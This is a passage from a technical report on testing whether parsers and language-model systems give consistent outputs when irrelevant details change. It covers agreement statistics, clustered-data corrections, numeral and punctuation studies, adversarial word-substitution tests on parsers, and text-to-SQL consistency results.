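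Easy test material makes both measures uninformative. Xu, Dickens and colleagues used them in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) to compare models with people on distorted images, and noted that undistorted images produced too few errors for misclassification agreement to be very informative. Error consistency, measured by kappa, can be 0 near perfect accuracy even when agreement is high. If a parser gets all 100 originals right and 95 of the edited versions right, its agreement is 95%, but its kappa is 0. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one of the two accuracies is perfect. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined.

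Unequal accuracies also limit kappa. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the input changes, the overlap is at most 0.80 and the expected overlap is 0.56, so kappa cannot exceed 0.55 even if every input the parser got wrong before the change is still wrong after it.

Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of kappa by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing items at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people, the main finding held up, and people agreed with each other more than with the models. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

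For B, a normal approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.27, which is too wide to show whether its errors before and after the edit are related. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Their advice on the number of items applies to parsers too, but their advice on accuracy is harder to follow, because a tester who picks difficult sentences to lower the accuracy is no longer measuring how the parser behaves on ordinary text.

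### Batch size

When a test uses several edits per sentence, a common score is the share of sentences for which all outputs match. This share tends to fall as edits are added. Suppose a parser gives each sentence its usual tree 98% of the time, independently for each edit. The chance that all n trees match is then about 0.98ⁿ, while the chance that a given pair matches stays at about 96%.

| Edits per batch | Batches in which all trees match | Pairs of trees that match |
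|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 96% |
| 200 | 2% | 96% |

The 36% and the 96% describe the same parser. A developer can use the 36% to judge whether to rely on one tree shape for all 50 versions, and the 96% to estimate how often two users with different years will get the same shape.

Another option is to compare every edited version with the original, but this gives the original too much influence. If the parser produces an unusual tree only for the original, none of the edited versions' trees will match it, even if they all match each other.

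A single formula covers the range between pairs and whole batches. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, study AI agents that attempt the same task several times. If an agent succeeds in s of N attempts, they estimate the chance that k new attempts would all succeed as

(s choose k) / (N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from N. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no failure. To measure consistency instead, a tester can compute the same fraction for each cluster of matching trees and add the results:

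Σ (nⱼ choose k) / (n choose k)

where nⱼ is the size of cluster j and n is the size of the batch. With k = 2, this is the share of matching pairs. With k = n, it is 1 if the whole batch matches and 0 otherwise. A batch of 50 with one odd tree scores 96% at k = 2, 80% at k = 10 and 0 at k = 50. Two studies with different batch sizes can use the same k to make their results comparable.

Milletarì and Kundu warn against averaging success rates and then raising the average to a power. The 36% figure was calculated that way, assuming that the parser is equally stable on every sentence. Suppose instead that it is perfectly stable on 90% of sentences and gives the usual tree only 80% of the time on the other 10%. The average is still 98%, but all 50 trees now match in about 90% of batches. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, such variation between sentences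 can only raise the chance that all attempts succeed. When the share of fully matching batches is far above the power formula's prediction, the instability is probably concentrated in a few sentences, and the tester should look at those first.

### Why the sentence is the unit

If a tester makes 50 edited versions of each of 100 sentences, the parser produces 5,000 trees, but they provide less information than trees from 5,000 different sentences. The versions of a sentence share nearly all their words, so if the parser is unstable on one, it is likely to be unstable on the others.

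*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a standard correction from survey sampling. Treating related observations as independent understates the variance of an average by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Suppose 10% of the 5,000 trees differ from the usual tree for their sentence, and ρ is 0.5. Treating all the trees as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. The design effect is 25.5, so the correct margin is about five times as wide, at 4.2 points.

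The same 5,000 parses would be more informative if the tester spread them over more sentences. With 1,000 sentences and five edits each, the design effect is 3 and the margin is 1.4 points. Large batches of edits are still useful for studying how many different trees one sentence can produce.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made a similar correction on real tests, recalculating the uncertainty of language models' scores on three benchmarks with related questions. One benchmark, MGSM, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, so the versions of a problem form a group much like a batch of edited sentences. The standard error of the MGSM score, which measures how much the score would vary between samples, rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points once Miller allowed for these groups. The standard error tripled for DROP, which has many questions about each passage.

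Adding more versions of the same sentences does not solve the problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted each of 20 tasks 20 times. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5. As they added attempts, the incorrect figure kept shrinking, while the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

If the tester cares only about the sentences in the test, such as a fixed set of 30 questions that a company's customers can ask, the results don't need to generalize to other sentences. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of edits, and testing more edits reduces it.

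The tester can usually compute one score per sentence and treat those scores as the data. Bootstrapping also works if each draw takes a whole batch, as in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models. For two parsers tested on the same sentences, Miller recommends averaging the differences between their scores on each sentence and computing the uncertainty of that average. This usually gives a narrower interval, because two parsers tend to have trouble with the same sentences.

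These methods are unreliable with too few sentences. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction. In simulations in *Position* (2025), a Bayesian model that includes the groups explicitly did better on small samples. Perfect scores need separate treatment, because bootstrapping a parser that never changed its output gives an interval of zero width. But A's 100 matching pairs are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 96%.

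### What to report

A tester with gold parses should report all five shares, because the pair scores above can be calculated from them. If each sentence has several edited versions, the tester can compare each version with the original, average the five shares within each sentence, and then average over sentences. In their study of numerals, Kalpakchi and Boye instead asked five questions about each batch.

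The five shares don't record whether the edited versions match each other, so the report also needs the share of matching pairs within each batch and the share of batches that match completely. With only one edit per sentence, both equal the agreement between the original and the edited version. For the two invented parsers, a minimal report would look like this:

| Figure | Gold parses needed? | A | B |
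|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | No | 100 | 100 |
| Edits per sentence | No | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pairs, with 95% interval | No | 100% (96% to 100%) | 67% (57% to 76%) |
| Batches that match completely | No | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy before and after | Yes | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| aaa, aab, aba, abb, abc | Yes | 80, 0, 0, 20, 0 | 65, 15, 15, 2, 3 |

The report should also state the rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same and the estimated share of invalid edits.

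## Running the test on syntactic parsers

Researchers have often measured how much accuracy parsers lose when irrelevant details change, but they have rarely checked whether the trees stay the same. *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (2023) names only one earlier study of parsing consistency, in which Kalpakchi and Boye changed the numbers in treebank sentences.

### How the numeral study worked

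Kalpakchi and Boye searched four treebanks (EWT for English, Talbanken for Swedish, SynTagRus for Russian and IU for Ukrainian) for sentences with a four-digit number. They searched each treebank's training set, from which parsers learn, and its development set, which developers use to compare versions of a parser. They found 2,184 sentences, 1,690 of them Russian.

They then drew 50 random numbers between 1100 and 2100 and put each one into every sentence, which gave a batch of 50 edited versions per original. They parsed everything with Stanza, a free toolkit that comes with ready-made parsers for many languages, and asked five questions:

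1. In how many batches are all the trees right?
2. How many trees in a batch are right, on average?
3. If the parser got the original wrong, in how many batches does it make the same error every time?
4. If the errors in a batch vary, how many clusters do the trees form?
5. How similar are trees from different clusters?

They answered the first two questions separately for original sentences the parser got right and those it got wrong. A tree counted as right only if it matched the gold parse under the strict rule described earlier, which they checked with the tree kernel.

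Most trees did not meet this demanding standard. Stanza parsed 24% to 26% of the English, Russian and Ukrainian training sentences completely correctly, but 72% of the Swedish ones.

### Results on the training sentences

The last column of the table adds the batches with one repeated error to the batches that were right throughout.

| Language | Original wrong: same error in the whole batch | Original right: at least one error in the batch | All batches with matching trees |
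|---|---|---|---|
| English | 101 of 170 (59%) | 4 of 53 (8%) | 150 of 223 (67%) |
| Swedish | 16 of 30 (53%) | 24 of 76 (32%) | 68 of 106 (64%) |
| Russian | 860 of 1,035 (83%) | 19 of 360 (5%) | 1,201 of 1,395 (86%) |
| Ukrainian | 52 of 75 (69%) | 3 of 27 (11%) | 76 of 102 (75%) |

A developer who wrote a rule from one tree could therefore expect the same tree for all 50 numbers in about two-thirds of English sentences and 86% of Russian ones.

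When the trees in a batch differed, they usually formed just two clusters. In each of the four English batches where the parser got the original sentence right but made at least one error, it alternated between the right tree and a single wrong one. Of the 53 wrong trees in those four batches, 45 came from the same sentence.

Changing the number in a sentence rarely repaired a wrong parse. When the original parse was wrong, the average number of correct parses among the 50 replacements ranged from 0.01 in Ukrainian to 3.4 in Swedish. But the parser got one Russian sentence wrong with its original number and right with 41 of the 50 replacements.

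Swedish accuracy fell from 71.7% on the originals to 66.7% on the edited versions, the largest drop among the training sets. Swapping one random year for another should fix about as many parses as it breaks, but the parser was trained on these sentences with their original years and may have partly memorised them. It parsed at least one Swedish original correctly but got all the edited versions of that sentence wrong. Kalpakchi and Boye suggest instead that the drop occurs because treebanks contain too many years from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Sentences from the training data cannot separate the two explanations, because their original years were both seen in training and mostly recent.

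Kalpakchi and Boye put the average inconsistency of errors at around 44%. They averaged the percentages for eight sets of sentences, so four Swedish development sentences count as much as 1,035 Russian training sentences. If every batch with a wrong original counts equally, the figure is 22% (347 of 1,565 batches). But Russian supplied four-fifths of those batches, so it is better to report each language separately.

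### The sentence with ten trees

The batch with the most clusters came from the English development set. In its shortened form, the sentence begins *Interim Palestinian leader and the front-runner in the upcoming Jan. 9, [year] presidential election Mahmoud Abbas talks*. In a correct tree, *election* would depend on *front-runner* as nmod, the relation for a noun that modifies another noun.

Stanza never produced that analysis. The published list includes 46 of the 50 trees. Stanza labelled *election* as a subject in six of these and as an apposition (a phrase that renames another noun) in the other 40. It labelled *Jan.* as nmod in eight and as part of a compound in 38. These labels occur in only four combinations, and all the other labels, tags and features are the same in every listed tree, so the rest of the variation must be in which word each word attaches to.

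The practical effect depends on the rule. A program that looks for the person talking would find *leader* labelled as a subject in every tree, but in six of them *election* is also labelled as a subject. The four numbers that appear twice in the list produced the same tree both times, so the variation came from the numbers, not from randomness in the parser.

The example also shows that changing a number can change distant parts of the tree. The year itself had the same tag and relation in all ten trees, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the problem.

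### Why LAS hardly moved

As mentioned earlier, Kalpakchi and Boye saw LAS move by less than one percentage point. A rough calculation shows how this can happen even if many batches are inconsistent. Suppose a third of sentences are unstable, the parser gives each of these an unusual tree for one number in five, and the unusual tree attaches two words out of 25 differently. The share of all words that change is then

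1/3 × 1/5 × 2/25 ≈ 0.5%

LAS would move by even less than that, because some changes repair errors and others only replace one error with another.

Even the share of completely correct sentences can hide the problem. For English training sentences, this share rose slightly, from 23.8% to 24.1%, although a third of the batches contained conflicting trees.

### How far the results reach

Most of the sentences came from the parsers' own training data, where a parser is likely to do unusually well. The development sets are a fairer test, but after exclusions three of them were tiny, with 14 sentences in English, five in Swedish and 28 in Ukrainian.

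Only the Russian development set, with 265 sentences, was large enough to check the main result, and it closely matched the training set. Among sentences the parser got wrong, it made the same error throughout in 173 of 212 batches (82%, against 83% in training). For the other three languages combined, it did so in only 16 of 43 development batches (37%), compared with 169 of 275 training batches (61%). With so few sentences this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the training figures for those languages may be too favourable.

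A new study could easily avoid this problem. Consistency tests need no gold parses, so a tester could collect thousands of sentences that mention a year, using newspapers or history books that are not in the parser's training data.

Stanza splits text into sentences before parsing it, and it sometimes broke one sentence into several. Kalpakchi and Boye excluded 46 originals for this reason, along with 44 edited versions of sentences that Stanza had originally split correctly. In those 44 cases, the new number caused the wrong split, which is itself an inconsistency. Because 31 of the 44 were Swedish, the exclusion makes the Swedish parser look a little more stable than it was.

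Finally, some of the numbers were prices or other quantities. Changing a quantity in Russian can change the correct tree, so a few of the Russian inconsistencies may not be faults.

### Removing and adding punctuation

In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) tested five English parsers, three using neural networks and two using older methods, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Under the annotation rules for this data, full stops attach to the root, and commas attach to the root or to the word on their left. Nothing attaches to either mark, so adding or removing one does not change the correct tree for the words.

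Søgaard and colleagues removed all the punctuation in one test and inserted commas and dots at random in others. The table gives the LAS, excluding punctuation marks, for three conditions. In the last column, each word had a 10% chance of an extra comma before it and a 10% chance of an extra dot after it.

| Parser | Normal text | No punctuation | Heavy extra punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUParser (neural) | 91.8 | 86.9 | 79.4 |
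| KGraphs (neural) | 91.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 |
| Stanford (neural) | 87.0 | 81.6 | 68.8 |
| TurboParser (older) | 89.4 | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| MaltParser (older) | 85.8 | 80.5 | 67.5 |
| UUParser, trained without punctuation | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

UUParser, the most accurate on normal text, lost 4.9 points when the punctuation disappeared, and its number of errors rose by 60%. (The text of the paper gives 5.4 points and 67%, but these figures do not match its own table.)

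Søgaard and colleagues conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive to punctuation than older ones. The neural parsers' errors rose by 42% to 60%, and the older parsers' by 37% to 40%. But these are relative increases, and a small loss of accuracy produces a large relative increase when a parser makes few errors to begin with. In percentage points, MaltParser lost more accuracy than UUParser, both when punctuation was missing and when there was too much of it.

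MaltParser and the Stanford parser had the biggest losses with heavy extra punctuation. They are the only two of the five parsers that cannot produce trees with crossing links. Extra marks attached to the root often create such links, so these two parsers sometimes could not produce the correct tree.

The last row of the table shows the parser that comes closest to being consistent in this experiment. Søgaard and colleagues trained a version of UUParser that ignores dots and commas, so adding or removing them cannot change its trees. It scored 2.0 LAS points lower than the standard version on normal text and 2.9 points higher on text without punctuation.

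The results are more mixed than the paper's claim that this version beats every standard parser whenever punctuation departs from the norm. With punctuation inserted at only 1% for each mark, the standard UUParser still led slightly, 90.1 to 89.8. On real informal text, this version beat all five standard parsers on customer reviews and football discussions, but UUParser did better on answers from a question site and TurboParser did better on tweets.

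*When Can You Prune Your Network?* (2026) also found little benefit from training on punctuation. It covers the parsing of spoken Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), where transcribers use special marks for things like repetitions and rephrasings. LAS was 4.1 points lower when the test data contained punctuation, and leaving punctuation out of the training data did no harm.

Both studies measured how much accuracy the parsers lost, not how consistent their output was. As shown earlier, the share of attachments that change is at least as large as the loss in accuracy, so UUParser must have changed at least 4.9% of its attachments, and possibly many more, when the punctuation was removed.

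Søgaard and colleagues assume, based on a 1978 study of reading, that people can still understand the edited sentences. This assumption is also open to some doubt, because removing a comma can sometimes allow a second reading, as in the earlier example about towns across the county.

### Searching for words that cause errors

The numeral and punctuation studies made their edits without looking at the parser's response. An adversarial attack instead searches for an edit that makes the system fail. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, attacked an English parser of the same general design as Stanza's. Their basic method has four steps:

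1. Hide each word in turn and see how much the parser's UAS falls, to find the words it relies on most.
2. Ask the language model BERT for up to 50 replacements for each of those words.
3. Discard replacements with a different part of speech.
4. Keep the replacement that lowers UAS the most, and repeat until a set share of the words has changed.

A stronger version of the attack also uses the parser's internal calculations to choose the words. Neither version is allowed to replace numerals, so neither would find the failures that Kalpakchi and Boye found.

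An attack succeeded if it caused a new error outside the links to the replaced words. In one example, changing *stock* to *exchange* in a sentence about "futures and stock markets" caused four wrong attachments. When the attacker could change up to 15% of the words, the basic method succeeded on 51% of sentences and the stronger one on 77%. The stronger method changed 2.4 words per sentence on average and cut UAS from 95.5 to 80.4.

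Zheng and colleagues also tested whether changing up to three words in one phrase could cause new parsing errors inside a separate phrase. The stronger attack succeeded on 40% of suitable sentences, and on 29% when at least one word had to separate the two phrases. For this test they allowed any replacement words, so many of the edited phrases were probably nonsense. The result still shows that a parser's analysis of one phrase can depend on words in an unrelated one.

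Some of the word substitutions were invalid because they changed the sentence's structure. Three researchers with experience in parsing examined 100 sentences from each attack, and a majority judged the structure unchanged in 75% of the basic attack's sentences and 80% of the stronger one's. If a fifth of the stronger attack's successes came from invalid edits, its success rate would fall from 77% to about 62%. The real rate could be even lower, because an edit that changes the correct tree is especially likely to be counted as a success.

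In *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2021) tried to make better edits by collecting replacements from four sources instead of one and then filtering them. The table shows how the success rate fell as they added filters.

| Filters | Sentences successfully attacked |
|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% |
| Also similar in meaning | 75% |
| Also accepted by a grammar checker | 71% |
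| Also about as predictable to a language model | 44% |

Twice as many attacks succeeded with the loosest filter as with the strictest. Some of the successes that the strictest filter removed were surely real parser errors, since an unusual but grammatical sentence should not confuse a parser. Even so, the drop shows how much a reported failure rate can depend on the choice of edits.

Human judges found that 85% of the sentences edited with all the filters on kept their structure. The basic attack by Zheng and colleagues had succeeded on 51% of sentences in the same set-up.

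Wang and colleagues then attacked eight English parsers, built from two parser designs and four ways of representing words as numbers. The attacks succeeded on 45% to 55% of sentences, depending on the parser. Unfamiliar words partly explained why the attacks worked. For one parser, the success rate fell from 55% to 46% when the attacker could use only words from the parser's training data.

### The effect of the random seed

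Training a neural parser starts from random values determined by a number called the seed. Two parsers that differ only in their seed usually have similar accuracy but make some different mistakes.

Wang and colleagues attacked two more copies of each parser with new seeds and found that the success rates were stable. But when they gave one copy the sentences they had edited to fool another, fewer attacks worked. The table shows the results for one of the two designs, with a row for each way of representing words.

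| Word representation | Success against the original target | Success against a copy with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| ELMo | 47.5% | 36.3% |
| ELECTRA | 50.6% | 34.8% |
| RoBERTa | 46.1% | 39.8% |

For the other design, the rates against a new copy were 35% to 41%. When the second parser used a different word representation, the rates for both designs fell to between 24% and 30%.

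In consistency tests, a parser's overall failure rate seems to be a fairly stable property of its design and training, but which sentences fail depends partly on chance. Kalpakchi and Boye tested one ready-made parser per language, so the sentence with ten trees might have had two, or one, if the same parser had been retrained. A developer who retrains a parser should rerun the whole test, not only the sentences that failed last time.

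The success rates of these attacks are the share of sentences for which an extensive search found at least one harmful edit, not rates of inconsistency. An ordinary edit would do damage much less often. The rates also exclude changes that left the score the same or raised it.

In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) measured something similar inside language models. They trained small programs, called probes, to recover facts about the syntax tree from a model's internal representation of a sentence. Then they replaced words with others of the same part of speech and recorded the worst drop in the probes' performance. Representations from BERT were about as fragile as those from much simpler models that give each word the same representation in every sentence. This method also measures lost accuracy, and a probe's mistakes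 may come partly from the probe rather than the language model.

### Parsers in 2025 and 2026

The parsers in these experiments are now old. Researchers have since turned large language models into parsers, either by fine-tuning a model (training it further on treebank sentences) or by giving an unchanged model written instructions, usually with a few examples.

Fine-tuned models have overtaken specialised parsers. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) trained models to write a table with one row per word, much like the one at the start of this report, filling in the tags first, then the heads and then the relations. In an early trial, a small OpenAI model reached 93.5 LAS when it worked in these three steps, compared with 91.4 when it produced everything at once. The best of their fine-tuned models had a higher LAS than the specialised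 parsers in all 17 languages tested.

Models that work only from instructions and examples vary much more. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) tests two open models on English, and *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) tests four models on Arabic. The table lists the main results. All the systems received text already divided into words.

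| Language model | Test | LAS | Specialised parser on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | English, fine-tuned | 94.1 | UDPipe 2.0: 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | English, three examples | 73.2 | Stanza 1.11.1: 88.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | English, three examples | 72.4 | Stanza 1.11.1: 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Arabic, ten examples | 88.2 | CamelParser2.1: 89.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Arabic, ten examples | 85.0 | CamelParser2.1: 89.3 |

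Scores can be compared only within a row or between rows that share a test. For example, both English studies used EWT, but Afridi and colleagues used a later release, left out punctuation and required relation subtypes to match.

The examples make a large difference. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3 on the Arabic test and GPT-5.2 scored 72.8. For each new sentence, Adel and colleagues chose the ten training sentences that shared the most character sequences with it, so the method still depends on a large treebank. Gemini was also at least 1,000 times slower than the specialised tools, and running it on the test sets cost over $200.

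The much lower score in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) should carry little weight. The paper reports an LAS of 7.9 for GPT-4o without examples and concludes that language models cannot produce coherent parses, but Matsuda and colleagues got 93.5 from the same model family after fine-tuning, and both open models in the English study scored above 62 without examples. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, so the table's scores probably understate what language models can now do.

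### What is still untested

All of these are accuracy results. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a consistency test of language models as syntactic parsers, or repeated the numeral study on a current specialised parser.

High accuracy limits how inconsistent a parser can be, because an attachment that is right both before and after an edit cannot have changed. If LAS, written as a fraction, is p both before and after the edit, at most 2(1 − p) of the attachments can change. This limit is about 12% for the fine-tuned gemma model, 24% for Stanza, and 54% for Qwen2.5-72B with three examples.

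A high LAS is much weaker evidence that a whole tree is correct. Sentences in the EWT test set average about 12 words. If errors fell on words independently, a parser with an LAS of 94.1 would get every attachment right in only about half of them (0.941¹² ≈ 0.48). Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but many sentences would still contain at least one mistake that could change when the year does.

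A tester could reuse Kalpakchi and Boye's method on a language model, with a few changes. Stanza gave the same tree each time a number was repeated, but a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Afridi and colleagues set the randomness setting to zero and fixed the seed, but they warn that this does not make a model on a company's servers fully repeatable. The tester should therefore parse each unchanged sentence several times to measure how much the parses disagree without any edit, and count only disagreement above that level as an effect of the edit.

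Language models can also alter the sentence they are supposed to parse. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) lists cases in which models added, dropped, split, merged or replaced words. In one, a model added *really* to *That's so cool*. When Gemini had to divide Arabic text into words itself, 56% of its errors in a sample were invented words, some of them English. If the words in two trees do not line up, the tester cannot compare their heads directly, so it is simplest to count the output as inconsistent.

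The choice of examples could also make the parser inconsistent. If a system picks examples by shared characters, replacing *1872* with *1654* may change which examples the model sees, and so change the tree. Afridi and colleagues pick examples whose part-of-speech tag sequences are similar to the input's. A year swap should leave the input's sequence the same as long as the tagger recognises both years as numbers. Their method raised LAS by 1.9 to 2.7 points over choosing examples by meaning. It might also make the parser more consistent, which a tester could check by running the same year swaps with each method.

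## Running the test on systems that write queries, tool calls and answers

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a query that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. To tell whether the edit or chance caused the change, the tester has to run the original and each edited version several times.

### Separating the edit from chance

The comparison needs two rates: how often two outputs for the same version match, and how often two outputs for different versions match. Let pₖ be the chance that the model returns structure k for the original question, and qₖ the chance that it does so for the edited one. Two outputs for the original match with probability Σpₖ², two for the edited version with probability Σqₖ², and one of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. The effect of the edit is the average of the within-version rates minus the between-version rate:

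(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²)/2 − Σpₖqₖ = ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the model produces each output with the same probability for both versions. When estimating the within-version rates, the tester should leave out comparisons of a run with itself, since these always match. The estimated effect can then fall slightly below zero by chance.

In the table, an invented model answers each version of a question ten times, using one of two query structures, A and B.

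| Original | Reworded | Matches within a version | Matches between versions | Most common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 A, 1 B | 2 A, 8 B | 72% | 26% | Changes |
| 6 A, 4 B | 4 A, 6 B | 47% | 48% | Changes |
| 10 A | 6 A, 4 B | 73% | 60% | Stays the same |

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester can pool the 20 outputs, split them at random into two groups of ten, and repeat this many times. About 0.5% of random splits differ at least as much as 9–1 and 2–8, so the rewording almost certainly had an effect. About 66% differ at least as much as 6–4 and 4–6, so that result is no evidence of an effect, even though the most common structure changed.

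A method that needs fewer runs is to turn off the randomness and run each version once. This works if users will run the model that way too. But if two queries are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one the model returns, so a slight sensitivity can look like a large one.

### Changes in the preferred query

Zhou and colleagues, whose canonical forms for SQL appeared earlier, ran each version of a question ten times with the randomness setting at 1. They used 200 questions from Spider, a standard benchmark of questions about databases. A language model reworded the questions, and the researchers checked by hand that each new version asked for the same thing. The majority structure of a version is the canonical form that occurs most often among its ten queries. Three scores compare these majorities:

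- **Cross-variant agreement** is the share of all pairs of versions, including the original, that have the same majority structure.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of edited versions whose majority structure differs from the original's.
- **The sensitive fraction** is the share of questions for which at least one edited version has a different majority structure from the original.

If an original question and its three paraphrases have the majority outputs A, A, B and B, two of the six pairs match, so cross-variant agreement is 0.33. Sensitivity is 0.67, and the question counts towards the sensitive fraction.

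A separate test on the same 200 questions kept the wording fixed and changed the order of the tables or columns in the database description. The results table covers five of the seven models.

| Model | Agreement, reworded | Questions with a changed majority, reworded | Agreement, reordered | Questions with a changed majority, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.33 | 180 of 200 | 0.49 | 128 of 200 |
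| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.49 | 154 | 0.73 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.66 | 103 | 0.81 | 52 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 79 | 0.90 | 29 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.89 | 39 | 0.96 | 13 |

Several different queries can all be correct, so GPT-5-mini's 180 questions do not amount to a failure rate of 90%. When Zhou and colleagues ran the model on all 1,034 unedited Spider questions, it gave at least eight right answers out of ten on 35% of them while using more than one structure. A question also counts among the 180 if only one of its paraphrases changed. On average, 62% of the paraphrases had a different majority from the original.

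Some of the changes must be due to chance. If a model writes structure A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of how the question is worded, two batches of ten runs will have different majorities about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. With five paraphrases, there is an 84% chance that at least one majority differs from the original's. If the split is 90–10, two batches will disagree only about 0.2% of the time. GPT-5-mini's query structure often varies between runs of the same question. On the unedited questions, its most common structure accounted for an average of 65% of the queries that the software could convert to canonical form. That average counts questions with no convertible query as zero, so it slightly understates how consistent the model is.

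Zhou and colleagues did not report a second batch of runs on the original questions, which would have measured the effect of chance directly. Their two tests still allow a rough check. Chance should affect both about equally, since they use the same models and questions, but every model's preferences were less consistent when the wording changed than when the schema changed. So rewording must have changed some preferences.

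Missing data complicates the ranking of the models. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 0.845 distinct structures per unedited question. A question with any convertible query has at least one structure, so for at least 15% of questions the software could not convert any of the model's ten queries. Yet 84% of the model's queries returned the right result. A tester should report conversion failures separately, because they can make a model's queries look less varied than they are.

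### Compiling queries from an intermediate form

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini fill in a JSON form with fields for the columns, tables, joins, conditions, grouping and sort order. A fixed program then compiled the form into SQL. Accuracy on Spider rose from 74.2% to 78.5%. The average share of correct queries that used the most common correct structure rose from 0.55 to 0.63.

Part of the second gain follows from the first, because questions with no correct query count as zero in that average. Across all queries, right and wrong, the number of distinct structures per question rose from 1.9 to 2.5. The experiment used only unedited questions, so it doesn't show whether the form makes a model less sensitive to wording.

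### Semantic parsers before large language models

In 2021, Huang, Li and colleagues tested three parsers that produced logical forms, which are formulas that a program can run against a database. They used three sets of questions, about job listings (Jobs), US geography (GeoQuery) and flights (ATIS). The table gives the accuracy of one parser, Coarse2Fine, before and after each edit. The starting accuracies differ because each edit applied to a different selection of questions.

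| Edit | Jobs | GeoQuery | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | 84.4 → 77.8 | 87.6 → 85.2 | 84.2 → 82.7 |
| Delete a function word | 84.2 → 81.5 | 85.7 → 72.6 | 83.1 → 73.2 |
| Replace function words | 84.2 → 71.6 | 87.0 → 82.3 | 86.1 → 68.2 |
| Replace content words | 79.1 → 76.9 | 87.4 → 70.9 | 85.6 → 68.9 |
| Translate and translate back | 84.4 → 46.1 | 86.9 → 56.3 | 86.6 → 63.3 |
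| Reorder the sentence | 84.9 → 48.8 | 90.8 → 48.9 | 87.0 → 52.1 |

Coarse2Fine's figures for deletion on GeoQuery are probably a misprint. They are identical to those for another parser, TranX, and they conflict with a separate result showing that Coarse2Fine still parsed 93.7% of the questions it had originally got right.

That separate measure, accuracy on questions whose original version was parsed correctly, was 53.9% for reordered GeoQuery questions. Multiplying it by the original accuracy of 90.8% gives 48.9% of questions right both times, which equals the accuracy after the edit, so reordering repaired essentially no wrong parses. The same calculation gives repair rates below one percentage point for most of Coarse2Fine's results on Jobs and GeoQuery. When an edit repairs so few parses, the fall in accuracy is a good measure of how many right parses it broke.

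A parser that was more accurate than another on the original questions could be less accurate on the edited ones. On Jobs, Coarse2Fine scored 83.6% and TranX 82.7% before the edits, but Coarse2Fine fell to 72.4% after them, while TranX fell to 78.8%.

The tests made the parsers look somewhat worse than they were. Huang, Li and colleagues counted an output as right only if it exactly matched the gold logical form. In one of their examples, a request for jobs using the language SQL, two parsers stated the language condition twice. The repetition doesn't change the meaning, but both outputs counted as errors. Some edits to the inputs were also poor. For example, one reordered version of *what is the lowest point in mississippi* is *in s0, the lowest point in mississippi*, which is no longer a question.

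### Scoring groups by their worst member

Information extraction systems turn sentences into short records of facts, such as (*the town*, *elected*, *a new council*, *in 1872*). *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROBUST, a benchmark that tests whether such systems find the same facts in differently worded sentences. It has 1,272 groups of about four sentences each. A program paraphrased sentences from an existing benchmark, CaRB, then people corrected the paraphrases and recorded the facts in each.

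The usual score for this task is F1, which combines precision and recall using the formula given earlier for LAS. ROBUST scores each group by the lowest F1 among its sentences.

| System | CaRB | ROBUST | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE6 | 55.2 | 35.8 | 35% |
| OpenIE4 | 53.9 | 33.9 | 37% |
| OpenIE5 | 52.0 | 32.3 | 38% |
| ChatGPT, ten examples | 51.6 | 27.5 | 47% |
| RnnOIE | 49.4 | 29.0 | 41% |
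| ClausIE | 45.5 | 29.6 | 35% |
| SpanOIE | 36.0 | 22.6 | 37% |

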